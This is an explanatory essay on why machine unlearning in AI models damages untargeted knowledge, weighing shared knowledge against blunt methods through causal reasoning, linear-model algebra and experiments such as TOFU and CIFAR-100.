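# Collateral damage from machine unlearning: shared knowledge or blunt methods?

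## Collateral damage from unlearning and two explanations of it

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it no longer shows some chosen body of knowledge, without training a new model from scratch. Most of the early work served privacy. A person can ask a company to delete their data, but deleting a database record does not remove what a model has already memorised from it. Safety researchers have since used the same tools to remove knowledge that would help someone make a weapon or break into a computer system. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) survey this newer use in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They define its goal as a model that shows none of the knowledge or behaviour in a chosen set of examples and performs as well as before on unrelated tasks.

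Unlearning often damages knowledge that the model was supposed to keep. Suppose a developer wants a language model to lose its knowledge of dangerous virology. A common test is WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), whose multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge include 1,273 on biology. After unlearning, the model does badly on those questions, as intended, but it may also do worse on questions about allergies. This example comes from *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a tool for measuring such spillover. *RippleBench* also cites earlier studies in which removing knowledge of biological threats also removed some of the model's knowledge of ordinary biology.

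Removing a model's knowledge of virology might damage its knowledge of the rest of biology because the model keeps both in shared structure. Or the procedure might be blunt and break more than it needs to. If the first explanation is right, developers have to decide how much biology to give up for safety, or train the model differently in the first place. If the second is right, they need to find a better procedure.

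### Forget set, retain set and damage

The forget set is the collection of texts, facts or examples whose influence the developer wants to remove. The retain set is the data the developer uses during unlearning to preserve the model's other abilities. *PrivUn* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of unlearning private information, formally defines the split as dividing the training data D into a forget set D_F and a retain set D_R, which is everything else. An unlearning algorithm takes the trained model and both sets, and should return a model that behaves like one trained from scratch on D_R alone. For a large language model, D_R would be most of the web, so in practice developers use a sample.

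Many papers also use "retain set" for the questions they use to test for damage, which usually come from a generic benchmark such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general academic knowledge. Rinberg and colleagues object to relying on generic benchmarks because hazardous virology and general exam questions come from quite different distributions. They think most of the damage is to knowledge that lies between the two, which goes untested.

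Two families of methods come up throughout research on unlearning. Training normally lowers a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts a text. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set, and a variant called GradDiff adds ordinary training on the retain set to limit the harm. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) instead changes the model's internal activations at a chosen layer. It pushes them towards a random vector when the model processes a forget text, and keeps them near their old values when the model processes a retain text.

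Collateral damage is loss of performance on material that the developer did not target. Write θ for the model before unlearning, θ′ for the model after it, and U(θ, c) for the model's score on a topic c, for instance the share of questions it answers correctly. Rinberg and colleagues define the change on that topic as

Δ(c) = U(θ, c) − U(θ′, c).

They then average Δ over all topics at the same semantic distance from the target, meaning topics equally close to it in subject matter. Plotting these averages against distance gives a ripple curve. If the curve starts high and drops quickly to zero, the model lost the target and little else.

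That definition compares the unlearned model with the original one. Another possible reference is a model θ_R that never saw the forget set at all, and bringing it in splits the damage into two parts:

U(θ, c) − U(θ′, c) = [U(θ, c) − U(θ_R, c)] + [U(θ_R, c) − U(θ′, c)].

Collateral damage can include both abilities the model would have lacked without training on the forget set and further losses caused by the unlearning run. If a study compares the unlearned model only with the original, it measures the total, and its results don't show how much comes from each source.

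### Three causes, two of them genuine sharing

Writers on the subject often speak of knowledge being "interconnected" and leave it there. At least three different things can lie behind the word.

One explanation of collateral damage is functional dependence, which means that an untargeted ability needs the targeted knowledge. Any model without the knowledge would also lack the ability, however carefully its developer removed the knowledge. For example, some of immunology depends on virology. Nobody can explain how a flu vaccine works without knowing something about the proteins on the surface of the virus, so a model that had truly lost its knowledge of those proteins could not explain the vaccine either.

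Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, define entanglement as shared structure (representations, processing pathways or parameters) between areas of knowledge. It is a property of a particular network, so two areas of knowledge may be entangled in one network but not in another. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of two researchers whose names often appear together in the training text although their work has nothing in common. Knowing about one does not require knowing about the other, yet a gradient-based method may suppress both. A model trained on text where the two names appeared in separate documents might well have represented them separately.

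A method artifact is damage that comes from how the unlearning was done and that an equally thorough method could avoid. Barez and colleagues describe this kind of damage from plain gradient ascent over all of a model's parameters, where the reversed gradient disrupts irrelevant knowledge along with the target. If the target is virology, for example, the irrelevant knowledge need not resemble virology to be damaged.

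Functional dependence and entanglement both count as genuine sharing because they exist before unlearning begins, whereas a method artifact is produced by the unlearning itself. Functional dependence makes some minimum amount of damage unavoidable in every model, while entanglement makes damage likely in the model studied but is not evidence about other models.

Rinberg and colleagues divide ripple into unavoidable and incidental, and their incidental category includes both entanglement and method artifact. Grouping these two is understandable, because they are hard to separate. Suppose the names of the two researchers share parameters, but a better method could remove one and spare the other. Both the sharing and the original method then contributed to the damage. It seems best to think of entanglement as a weakness in the model that may or may not lead to damage, depending on the method.

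### Who holds what

Barez and colleagues make the most common argument for why successful unlearning must do some damage. A single fact is fairly local, but a capability arises when many pieces of knowledge work together, possibly from different fields, and each piece can be harmless. They describe models that rebuild a security exploit from basic programming concepts, or that lose one chemical synthesis but work out how to make a harmful substance from other materials. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) traces the problem to the training data, because many dangerous items can be put together from information that is innocuous or has significant legitimate uses. Rinberg and colleagues argue that removing a capability cleanly would therefore also mean removing the harmless fragments, which are ordinary chemistry, biology and programming.

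The argument is sound but covers less than it first seems to. The dangerous capability depends on the benign knowledge, but not vice versa, so a model can lack a synthesis recipe and still know all the chemistry behind it. The chemistry is at risk only if the developer also wants the model to be unable to work the recipe out again. Even then, the developer need not remove every relevant fact. If facts A, B and C are together enough for the capability, a model without it must lack at least one of them, and the developer could choose the one that ordinary users will miss least. Alternative routes to the capability make this harder, because the developer must block each one. The amount of unavoidable damage therefore depends on the number of routes and on how strictly one defines "forgotten". Barez and colleagues argue this from examples, not measurements.

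They also describe a harm that the fragments argument doesn't cover. Knowledge of software vulnerabilities helps attackers, but defenders need it too, and a model that has lost it may fail to notice similar vulnerabilities in a new setting. This is functional dependence in the full sense, because the useful ability requires the same knowledge the developer wanted to remove.

In work on privacy, Chen and colleagues make the bolder claim that ripple effects make it "fundamentally impossible to selectively forget specific data while preserving related information". Functional dependence can't be the reason, because private details are about as isolated as facts get, and one employee's phone number doesn't depend on another's. On this account, the details are linked because training on them moves the model's parameters in similar directions, so a step that erases one tends to erase others. If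 that is right, entanglement reaches even facts that have no logical connection, and a developer can't predict from the subject matter which facts will be affected.

The evidence is much weaker than the word "impossible" suggests. In the study, forgetting spread from some private records to others, all of which the experiment aimed to remove. MMLU scores stayed fairly stable under most of the methods. The Enron records were also presented as questions with a single template, which asks for a given type of detail about a given person. A method that only taught the model to stop answering questions in that format could produce much the same pattern. So the study gives good reason to doubt that unlearning affects only the forget set, but much less reason to think that knowledge worth keeping must also be lost.

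Rinberg and colleagues take the opposite view, at least about the pattern of damage. They describe the ripple curve as a property of the unlearning method, because different methods left differently shaped curves on the same model, while a given method left nearly the same curve on different models. If the damage came from how a particular network stores biology, it should have varied more between models.

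That inference has a gap. The cross-model check covered four model families for one method, ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), but only two for RMU, and all the models were instruction-tuned and trained mostly on English text. Networks that learn from similar text may well develop similar entanglement, in which case the entanglement account would also predict a stable curve. Functional dependence predicts stability more directly, because immunology relies on the same knowledge from virology whatever the model. The differences between methods on a single model are stronger evidence than the stability across models.

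A third view is that collateral damage depends on both the network's structure and the unlearning method. Wybitul and colleagues call entanglement "one of the causes" of the damage. They ran the same unlearning methods on small models that differed in how much they separated biology from other knowledge. The models with more separation generally did better, but how much better depended heavily on the method. On this view, the network's structure determines what is exposed to damage, and the method determines how severe the damage is. A gentle method on an entangled model and a crude one on a well-separated model could therefore get the same score, and the score alone would not be enough to distinguish the two cases.

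### Fat-handed interventions

If a developer removes a model's knowledge of virology and its score on allergy questions also falls, this doesn't show that the model stores the two together. The unlearning method may have damaged the allergy knowledge directly. Philosophers of causation call an intervention "fat-handed" when it directly changes something besides its target.

Woodward (2007) explains causation through hypothetical experiments. X is a cause of Y, in the broad sense, if some intervention on X alone would change Y under some setting of the other variables. Woodward's longer 2003 account requires, among other conditions, that every causal path from the intervention to Y run through X. An intervention that also affects Y by another path is fat-handed, as when someone with thick fingers aims for one piano key and presses two. Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive relevance,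 mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, base a criterion on fat-handedness and cite Scheines's *The Similarity of Causal Inference in Experimental and Non-Experimental Studies* for the definition.

When unlearning one topic also damages another, the damage alone doesn't show whether the two rely on shared knowledge, because a blunt method could harm both. Similarly, if someone empties a bucket of water over a desk and the lamp and radio both go dead, that doesn't show whether they share a fuse.

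An unlearning run aimed at virology changes the model's weights, possibly millions or billions of them, and the virology score falls as a result. If the allergy score falls too, that is evidence of a common basis only if the run could affect allergy knowledge solely through virology knowledge or through something the two share. Gradient ascent over all the parameters doesn't guarantee this. The two scores could fall together because the subjects share a basis and the run was narrow, or because they have separate bases and the run hit both. Seeing both scores fall is therefore not enough to tell which explanation is right.

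Baumgartner and Gebharter reach the same impasse in studying how scientists find out that a process is part of a larger mechanism. Their example is the mimosa, a plant. Touching it causes its leaves to fold and, at the same time, potassium ions to leave certain cells. A model in which the ion release is part of the folding implies exactly the same correlations as a model in which the two are separate effects of the touch.

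Greater damage to near topics than to far ones helps only slightly in deciding between the two explanations. A method that suppresses whatever resembles the forget set in vocabulary will also damage near topics most, because they use the same words, even where the underlying knowledge is quite separate.

Fat-handed interventions can provide some evidence if there are many of them. Baumgartner and Gebharter argue that if every known way of changing the whole also changes one of its parts, the best explanation is a real tie between them, because a coincidence of separate causes would not explain why nobody ever finds a way to change the whole without changing that part. Similarly, if many different unlearning methods all removed virology thoroughly and none spared allergies, the most likely explanation would be that the two share a basis. This evidence is indirect, and a single method that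 removed virology thoroughly but spared allergies would overturn it.

The argument is weaker still for neural networks, for two reasons. First, it requires methods that differ substantially from one another, but at least four of Rinberg and colleagues' eight, including two versions of RMU, work by scrambling the model's internal representations of forget texts. Second, it is impossible in principle to change a mimosa's folding without changing any of the processes that make it up, but no such rule is known to connect virology and allergies, so perhaps nobody has yet built a narrow enough tool.

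Inference in the other direction looks stronger. If a method removes a model's knowledge of virology and its knowledge of immunology survives intact, then the immunology did not depend on the virology. This only holds if the virology was really removed. Barez and colleagues warn that unlearning by fine-tuning typically masks a capability and leaves the patterns behind it mostly in place. If the virology was only suppressed, so that it no longer appears in the model's answers, it could still be supporting the immunology.

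### What each explanation predicts

We can tell the two explanations apart by changing one ingredient of an unlearning run at a time. Wybitul and colleagues list the model, the data and the algorithm as ingredients of any run. The reference model used to measure damage is a fourth. Each prediction below assumes that a single explanation accounts for all the damage.

| What changes | Functional dependence | Entanglement in this network | Method artifact |
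|---|---|---|---|
| The method | Damage stays, whatever the method | The same neighbours stay at risk; the amount varies | Size and pattern change; some equally thorough method avoids the damage |
| The retain data | No repair, unless the data teach the target again | Data about the exposed neighbours help most | Generic data may help as much, or a gentler run may need none |
| The model | Same damage in every model that relied on the target | Less damage where the model keeps the two areas apart | Similar damage under the same method |
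| The reference | Damage disappears against a model that never learned the target | Damage remains | Damage remains |

No single row distinguishes all three explanations. Changing the reference isolates functional dependence but does not distinguish entanglement from artifact. Changing the model does distinguish those two, but functional dependence and artifact both predict little change, so stable ripple curves across models fit either of them. On the joint view, the effects of these changes interact, so a better-separated model should help more under some methods than under others.

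None of these changes perfectly isolates the property it targets. Wybitul and colleagues concede that they could not alter entanglement alone. Their change to the training procedure affected entanglement and possibly other properties of the model, so it may be somewhat fat-handed too.

The rows about method, retain data and model also hold only at matched forgetting, meaning that the runs being compared have lost the same amount of target knowledge. A method that removes half as much virology as another will usually spare more biology, so it would look more precise only because it removed less.

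## Theory: what simple models predict about which neighbours are harmed

In a linear model, a few lines of algebra show exactly what unlearning changes, which nobody can yet trace for each fact in a language model. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) works through this algebra and tests its predictions on image classifiers. The paper measures damage against a model retrained from scratch without the forget set, so the comparison excludes functional dependence.

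### Gradient ascent on a single example

A linear regression represents each example as a list of numbers x, its features. It predicts an outcome by multiplying each feature by a learned weight and adding the results. This sum is ⟨x, θ⟩, where θ is the list of weights. The same operation on two examples, ⟨x_q, x_f⟩, gives their overlap. If both examples have length 1 as vectors, their overlap is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

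Suppose a developer wants the model to forget one example, x_f. Let r_f be the model's error on it (the prediction minus the correct value), and take half the squared error as the loss. The gradient of this loss is r_f x_f, so one step of gradient ascent with step size η adds η r_f x_f to the weights. The error on the forgotten example then becomes

r_f(t+1) = (1 + η‖x_f‖²) · r_f(t).

It grows by the same percentage at every step, like a debt with compound interest. The step also changes the error on a retained example x_q, but only to the extent that x_q overlaps with x_f:

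r_q(t+1) = r_q(t) + η⟨x_q, x_f⟩ · r_f(t).

Adding up T steps gives the total shift in the prediction for x_q:

r_q(T) − r_q(0) = ⟨x_q, x_f⟩ · M · r_f(0), where M = [(1 + η‖x_f‖²)^T − 1] / ‖x_f‖².

To get from this shift to expected damage, Dolgova and Stich assume that the data follow a linear rule plus random noise with variance σ². With many training examples, the original model's error on x_f is almost pure noise, so its expected square is about σ². Deleting one example out of many also hardly changes the fit, so the retrained model predicts nearly the same values as the original. The expected extra squared error on x_q, compared with the retrained model, is therefore

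⟨x_q, x_f⟩² · M² · σ²,

plus a remainder that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n as the number of examples n grows. (Dolgova and Stich use the full squared error as their loss, so η appears doubled in their version.)

The geometry of the data determines the overlap. For features of a given length, M depends only on the step size and the number of steps, so it is mainly a property of the method.

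In an invented example, features have length 1, the step size is 0.1 and the starting error is 1. After 10 steps, the prediction for a retained example with overlap 0.9 has shifted by about 1.43, and the prediction for one with overlap 0.3 has shifted by about 0.48. Overlap fixes the ratio between neighbours, so after any given number of steps the close neighbour has shifted three times as far as the distant one, and its extra squared error is nine times as large. The method fixes the overall size of the damage. After 50 steps, the prediction at overlap 0.3 has shifted by about 35, far more than the close neighbour's prediction shifts in 10 steps.

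Because the two factors multiply, this simple case fits the view that the network and the method jointly cause the damage. Halving the overlap cuts the extra squared error to a quarter, which in absolute terms is a large reduction under an aggressive run but a very small one under a gentle run.

The forgotten example's own prediction shifts by ‖x_f‖² · M · r_f(0), so a neighbour's shift is always the same fraction of it, ⟨x_q, x_f⟩/‖x_f‖². Two ascent runs with different step sizes therefore do identical damage once they have shifted the forgotten example's prediction equally far. Smaller steps help only if the developer also stops sooner and accepts less forgetting.

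To match retraining, the developer would have to stop the ascent almost immediately. Dolgova and Stich checked their formula on synthetic data with 5,000 training examples and 10 features, and the extra error did increase with overlap. For a data set of that size, standard regression theory implies that deleting and retraining would raise the error on a typical deleted example by about 0.2%, whereas ten steps of ascent in the worked example raise it by 159%. So nearly all of the damage in this example comes from raising the error on the forgotten example much further than its removal requires.

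The growth is explosive partly because the gradient of squared error increases with the error. With the logistic loss that many classifiers use, each ascent step on a linear model can change a score by only a limited amount, so the shift grows at most in proportion to the number of steps.

### When a better step can spare the neighbours

Overlap need not harm a neighbour, because the developer doesn't have to follow the ascent direction exactly. *How Hard Can It Be?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compares the gradients of the forget loss and the average retain loss to work out when a small update can raise the first without raising the second. If the gradients point in similar directions, an update that raises the forget loss tends to raise the retain loss too, but the developer can often remove the part that raises the retain loss and keep the rest.

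Their condition depends on s, the rise in forget loss that the developer demands as a share of the largest rise that a step of that length could achieve. Some damage to the average retain loss is unavoidable only if the cosine between the gradients exceeds √(1 − s²). At a cosine of 0.3, damage is unavoidable only if the developer demands more than 95% of the largest possible rise. At 0.9, the threshold is about 44%. A careful method can therefore usually avoid this damage when entanglement is moderate, but must forget slowly or accept some damage when it is strong.

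Chen, Niu and colleagues also tried this on the language model Llama-2-7B. The forget and retain gradients had a larger dot product, on average, when the retain data contained paraphrases of the forget data, but one version of their method still raised the forget loss and lowered the retain loss. This guarantee applies to the average retain loss, so a few close neighbours could get worse while the retain set as a whole improved. It also applies to only one step at a time, and in their image experiments the conflict between the two goals grew as unlearning went on.

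### Random labels and the limits of fine-tuning

Another common method replaces the labels of the forget examples with random ones and continues training. Dolgova and Stich analyse it in logistic regression, a linear model that sorts examples into two classes. The model gives each example a score, where 0 means a 50% probability for each class and a higher score means a higher probability of the first. They assume at least as many features as examples, so that the model can fit its training data exactly.

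With several forget examples, a single overlap no longer describes how exposed a retained example is. One instead asks how much of it can be built by adding up multiples of the forget examples. The closest such combination is the retained example's projection onto their span. If the developer uses no weight decay (a common setting that steadily shrinks all the weights), the result is exact:

shift in the score of x_q = Σ α_i · (shift in the score of forget example i),

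where the α_i are the multiples in that combination. For a single forget example, α is ⟨x_q, x_f⟩/‖x_f‖², the same fraction as under gradient ascent. Suppose, as an illustration, that the projection of a retained example is half of one forgotten example, and that both start with a score of 4, or about 98% confidence. By the time random labels have pushed the forgotten example's score to 0, the retained example's score has dropped to 2, or about 88%.

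An obvious remedy is to fine-tune on the retain set during unlearning. Dolgova and Stich prove that if the developer uses the whole retain set and the weight decay is vanishingly small, the scores of the retained training examples themselves return on average to those of the retrained model.

New inputs that resemble the forget set recover less fully than retained training examples. Suppose a new input is half a retained example and half a forgotten one. The retrained model gives the retained example a score of 4. It gives the forgotten one a 3, because it has learned from similar data, so the new input gets 3.5. In the unlearned model, fine-tuning keeps the retained example at 4, but the random labels keep the forgotten one at 0, so the new input gets 2. A developer who checked only the retained training examples would miss this damage.

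More fine-tuning cannot close this gap because the run already fits every retained example perfectly. The remaining error comes from the score of 0 that the random labels impose on the forgotten example.

### Target mismatch

Dolgova and Stich use the term "target mismatch" for cases where an unlearning method trains a model to give different outputs on the forget set than a retrained model would. Nearby inputs share features with the forget set, so the wrong outputs spread to them.

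A model retrained without an example can often still classify it correctly. When Dolgova and Stich deleted half the training pictures of couches and retrained an image classifier, the new model still recognised 47% of the deleted couches, having learned from the other half. The figure was 55% for sharks and 86% for roads. Unlearning with random labels or gradient ascent ignores these differences and pushes the model away from the correct answer even where the retrained model would have given it.

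When the forget set is chosen at random, an unlearned model's accuracy on it should roughly match its test accuracy, because the retrained model has never seen the deleted examples and they are no different from fresh test data. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont et al., 2025) proves that the probability that the retrained model's accuracy on m deleted examples differs from its test accuracy by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2mε²). With 1,000 deleted examples, a gap of five percentage points or more has a probability of at most 1.4%. A method that drives accuracy on such a set far below test accuracy has therefore moved away from the retrained model.

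Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also study the combination of ascent and descent that GradDiff uses. They find cases in logistic regression, with correlated forget and retain data, where this combination moves the model away from the retrained one starting with the first step. Stopping early can't fix this, so the developer would do better to keep the original model.

*Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) describes an earlier version of the idea as the "missing targets" problem. Without the retrained model, a developer doesn't know what loss to aim for on each forget example. When training went on too long in a test on photographs, many examples became less well unlearned. Dolgova and Stich also explain where the resulting errors spread.

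This analysis applies most directly when the aim is to imitate retraining, as in privacy work. A developer removing hazardous knowledge may not care what a retrained model would have known, and may want the model to fail on the forget set even where it would have learned the answer from harmless data. Some of the mismatch with a retrained model is then deliberate, but the same algebra applies, and imposing those failures can still harm performance on nearby inputs.

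### Better targets on the same network

Dolgova and Stich first looked for the predicted pattern in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They made a network forget every 9, using either gradient ascent or random labels, and repeated this ten times. Digits that the network represented as closer to 9 lost more accuracy, compared with a network retrained without the 9s. The result illustrates the pattern more than it tests it, because there were only nine other digits to compare.

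Their main experiment used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, and ResNet-56, a standard image classifier. They deleted half of the couch pictures and compared several unlearning methods with full retraining. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. Influence Unlearning estimates how the deleted pictures shaped the weights and subtracts that effect.

| Method | Deleted couches | Retained couches | New couches | All retained pictures |
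|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 47.4 | 99.7 | 49.6 | 99.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 68.6 | 66.6 | 31.0 | 98.6 |
| Random labels | 73.2 | 88.2 | 50.2 | 94.6 |
| Influence Unlearning | 70.6 | 74.6 | 32.0 | 99.6 |
| Local Teacher Distillation | 53.4 | 97.4 | 43.0 | 99.4 |

Gradient ascent lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points across all the retained pictures but by 33 points on the retained couches. An average over a hundred categories almost completely hides damage to one of them. Despite this damage, the model recognised more of the deleted couches after gradient ascent than after retraining, so it had forgotten too little.

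Local Teacher Distillation is Dolgova and Stich's own method, and its purpose is to reduce target mismatch. Since the retrained model's outputs are unavailable, the method estimates them with a small substitute:

1. Find the 1,000 retained pictures that the original network represents as most similar to the forget set.
2. Train a small network, the teacher, on those pictures with their correct labels. The teacher never trains on a deleted picture.
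3. Show the teacher the deleted pictures and record the probabilities it gives to its three likeliest categories.
4. Fine-tune the original network on the retain set and on the deleted pictures, with those probabilities as the targets.

The loss on retained couches fell from 33 points under gradient ascent to about 2 under the new method. Weaker forgetting can't explain the improvement, because the new method also removed more of the deleted couches than the other methods in the table. Every method started from a network trained in the same way, so the couches were no less entangled for the new method. Most of the damage gradient ascent did to the retained couches therefore came from the method itself. The new method's advantage is less clear on new couches, where random labels came closer to retraining but left far more of the deleted couches intact.

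It is harder to say how much of the gain came from better targets. Dolgova and Stich repeated the experiment with teachers trained on randomly chosen or very dissimilar pictures. These teachers almost never recognised a deleted couch, so their targets were poor, yet accuracy on the retained couches stayed at 96% to 98%. Something else in the procedure must have protected the retained couches, most likely fine-tuning on the retain set.

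The better targets made a difference on deleted and new couches. With poor targets, accuracy on the deleted couches dropped to between 16% and 20%, far below the retrained model's 47%. Accuracy on new couches fell 12 points short of the retrained model's, compared with 7 points with the better targets. The theory predicts this pattern, in which retained training examples recover but new inputs are still affected. However, the difference on new couches is no larger than the typical variation between runs, so it is only weak support.

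The teacher has to learn from scratch because the original network's internal features still carry information from the deleted pictures. In a further variation, Dolgova and Stich built a teacher on those features. It recognised 98.5% of the deleted couches, and its targets trained the model to retain that information.

In five other categories, the method came closest to retraining on a combined score of four measures, and it was best or second best on the affected category. But when Dolgova and Stich deleted 90% of the couches, accuracy on the few that remained was 23 points lower than with retraining. A teacher probably has little information to use when so few similar pictures are left. They also tested the method on photographs of house numbers with a small transformer, an architecture closer to that of language models. The method came closest to retraining on the affected digit, but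 when 90% of that digit's pictures were deleted, another method did better on the combined score.

### From linear models to language models

The formulas treat each example's features as fixed, but a neural network learns its features and may change them during unlearning. The formulas still hold approximately for a network if its weights change so little that its output changes almost linearly with them. *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses this assumption to extend a linear analysis of repeated unlearning to networks, replacing the features with the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights. The assumption fails when unlearning moves the weights far, as when gradient ascent diverges in a language model.

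Dolgova and Stich tested image classifiers with at most 100 labels, not language models, and used a forget set of similar pictures from a single category. A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens at each step, and a forget set about virology covers many different facts. Dolgova and Stich suggest grouping a mixed forget set into clusters, possibly with a separate teacher for each, but leave that for future work. Retraining a large language model for comparison is also usually too expensive, although models trained on filtered data can sometimes stand in.

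Some evidence suggests that the same neighbours are at risk in language models. *What Should LLMs Forget* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's answers to retained questions drifted further from its original answers when the model represented those questions as closer to the forget set. While the paper's own unlearning method ran, these distances changed by only 1.1% on average and the questions' order by distance stayed almost the same, which suggests that treating the geometry as fixed may be reasonable for a mild method.

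But Xu and colleagues compared the unlearned model with the original, not with a retrained one, so functional dependence may account for some of the drift. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, also treat retained examples that correlate strongly with the forget set as the most vulnerable. Their method first forgets the target while protecting the less related examples, then adjusts the model to recover the close ones. They report that it forgets better and preserves more accuracy than earlier methods on image tasks and on safety benchmarks for language models. If these results hold up, close neighbours in a language model are easily damaged but can sometimes be recovered.

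## Mechanism studies: gradient ascent that diverges and output that breaks

In the linear models, most of the damage came from pushing the forgotten example much further than removing it required. Gradient ascent on a language model has the same weakness. It can also break the model's output so badly that a low test score no longer shows whether the model has lost any knowledge.

### A loss with no lower limit

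A language model gives each possible answer y to a prompt x a probability π_θ(y|x), where θ stands for the model's weights. Write E_F and E_R for averages over the forget set and the retain set. Three widely used methods minimise these losses:

L_GA = E_F[log π_θ(y|x)]

L_GradDiff = E_F[log π_θ(y|x)] − λ · E_R[log π_θ(y|x)]

L_NPO = (2/β) · E_F[log(1 + (π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))^β)]

GA is gradient ascent, and λ sets the weight of GradDiff's retain term. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proposed NPO as a replacement for GA. In NPO, π_ref is the original model and β is a positive constant that the developer chooses.

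Minimising L_GA means raising the ordinary training loss, −log π_θ, which grows without limit as the answer's probability approaches zero. Halving that probability always lowers L_GA by 0.69, whether it drops from 50% to 25% or from one in a billion to one in two billion. GA therefore keeps changing the weights long after the model has stopped giving the answer. GradDiff's retain term penalises changes that hurt the retain set, but the forget term still has no lower bound.

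NPO's loss can't fall below zero, because the ratio inside the logarithm is never negative. It is still a close relative of GA. For a single example, let R = log(π_θ/π_ref), so that the loss is (2/β) · log(1 + e^(βR)). When β is very small, e^(βR) is about 1 + βR, and the loss becomes

(2/β) · log(2 + βR) ≈ (2/β) · log 2 + R.

The first term doesn't depend on the weights, and R differs from log π_θ only by a constant, so minimising the NPO loss becomes the same as minimising the GA loss as β goes to zero.

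At larger values of β, each example's NPO gradient is its GA gradient multiplied by a weight

W = 2π_θ^β / (π_θ^β + π_ref^β).

W is 1 at the start, when the two models are identical, and shrinks as the model forgets the example. Suppose β is 0.1 and the forgotten answer is 20 tokens long. Once each token has become ten times less likely, the whole answer is 10^20 times less likely. The ratio raised to the power β is then 0.01 and W is about 0.02, so NPO's gradient on that example is about a fiftieth of GA's.

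Zhang and colleagues show how much this matters with a proof for logistic regression, for forget examples that barely overlap with one another. Under GA, the model's distance from its starting point grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Under NPO, the distance also keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of that number. Going from 1,000 steps to 10,000 makes GA's distance about ten times as large, but adds only about as much to NPO's distance as going from 100 to 1,000 did.

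### The collapse experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested this on TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 question-answer pairs about each. They fine-tuned the language model Llama-2-7B-chat on all 200 authors and then tried to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. For comparison, they trained another model only on the authors to be kept.

The paper measures model utility, which covers general ability and real-world knowledge, and forget quality. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with the retrained one on the forget set. A value above 0.05 means the test does not detect a difference between the two models, which the paper treats as meaningful forgetting.

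Gradient ascent (GA) quickly reduced utility to zero. Forget quality rose briefly and then fell, because the model produced gibberish, whereas a retrained model gives fluent wrong answers. The model's output probabilities also moved rapidly away from the original model's. Zhang and colleagues call this "catastrophic collapse". In the 1% task, GA reached its best forget quality at the sixth gradient step and then got much worse, and adding a retain loss didn't prevent the decline. Stopping early would help, but the right moment varied from run to run with no clear pattern.

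NPO was far more stable. On the 5% task, only NPO-based methods got above 0.05, and on the 10% task, only NPO with a retain loss did so while preserving most of the model's utility.

GA's collapse is clear evidence of a method artifact. None of the model's other knowledge depends on fictional authors, so functional dependence can't explain the loss. Both methods started from the same network and used the same forget set, so entanglement can't explain why GA did more damage than NPO. NPO also came closer than GA to the retrained model on the forget set, so it didn't do less damage by forgetting less.

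Protecting the model sometimes also helped it forget the target authors. When Zhang and colleagues raised the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2, both utility and forget quality improved. Forget quality worsened again only when they raised the weight further, towards 5. They suggest that the retain loss preserves the style and structure of answers, leaving NPO to remove the facts.

### What NPO still damages

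Later work found that NPO also has serious side effects. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (Zhou, Zytko and colleagues, 2025) reports that utility fell from 0.76 to 0.11 when NPO was run on TOFU's 5% task.

Zhou and colleagues suspected that NPO was suppressing the wrong words. An answer about an author's birthplace contains a city, which the model should forget, but also ordinary words such as "was born in", which it needs for every other author. They used GPT-4 to separate the two kinds of word and applied NPO only to the words the model should forget. Utility still fell by 74%. The model also got worse at predicting the ordinary words, although the loss no longer targeted them.

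Adding ordinary training on those words made utility decline much more slowly at a comparable forget quality. The forgotten and retained answers clearly share at least common words and sentence patterns. But a modest change to the loss protected much of what they share, so most of this damage was avoidable too.

Part of the remaining problem lies in how a model turns scores into probabilities. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a token's probability depends on how its logit compares with all the others. A method can therefore make a token less likely either by lowering its logit or by raising the logits of other tokens. If one takes a step of gradient ascent directly on the logits, with step size η, the forgotten token t and any other token j change by

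Δz_t = −η(1 − p_t) and Δz_j = +η · p_j.

The tokens that are already likely gain the most. If one alternative has a probability of 90% and another 5%, the first gains 18 times as much as the second, which widens the gap between them before the next step. In a real network all the logits come from shared weights, so the changes don't follow these ratios exactly, but this feedback may help explain why collapsed models so often repeat a single word.

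Zhou and colleagues replaced NPO's probability ratio with a difference in the forgotten tokens' own logits, so that raising other tokens' logits no longer reduces the loss. Combined with the training on ordinary words, this change kept most of the model's utility while achieving about as much forgetting as the NPO-based methods.

### Broken output and lost knowledge

A model that only repeats one word will fail every open-ended question, even if it still knows the answer. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes a model that repeated "always" after gradient ascent. Its scores on the forgotten answers were close to zero, which the usual measures count as successful forgetting. If the same model repeats "always" when asked about an untargeted subject, those measures will count the answer as collateral damage.

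Refusal can also be mistaken for lost knowledge. Some methods train a model to answer "I don't know" to questions from the forget set, and Zhang and colleagues observed such models giving the same answer to common-sense questions. A model may also know the answer but fail to give it in the form the test requires.

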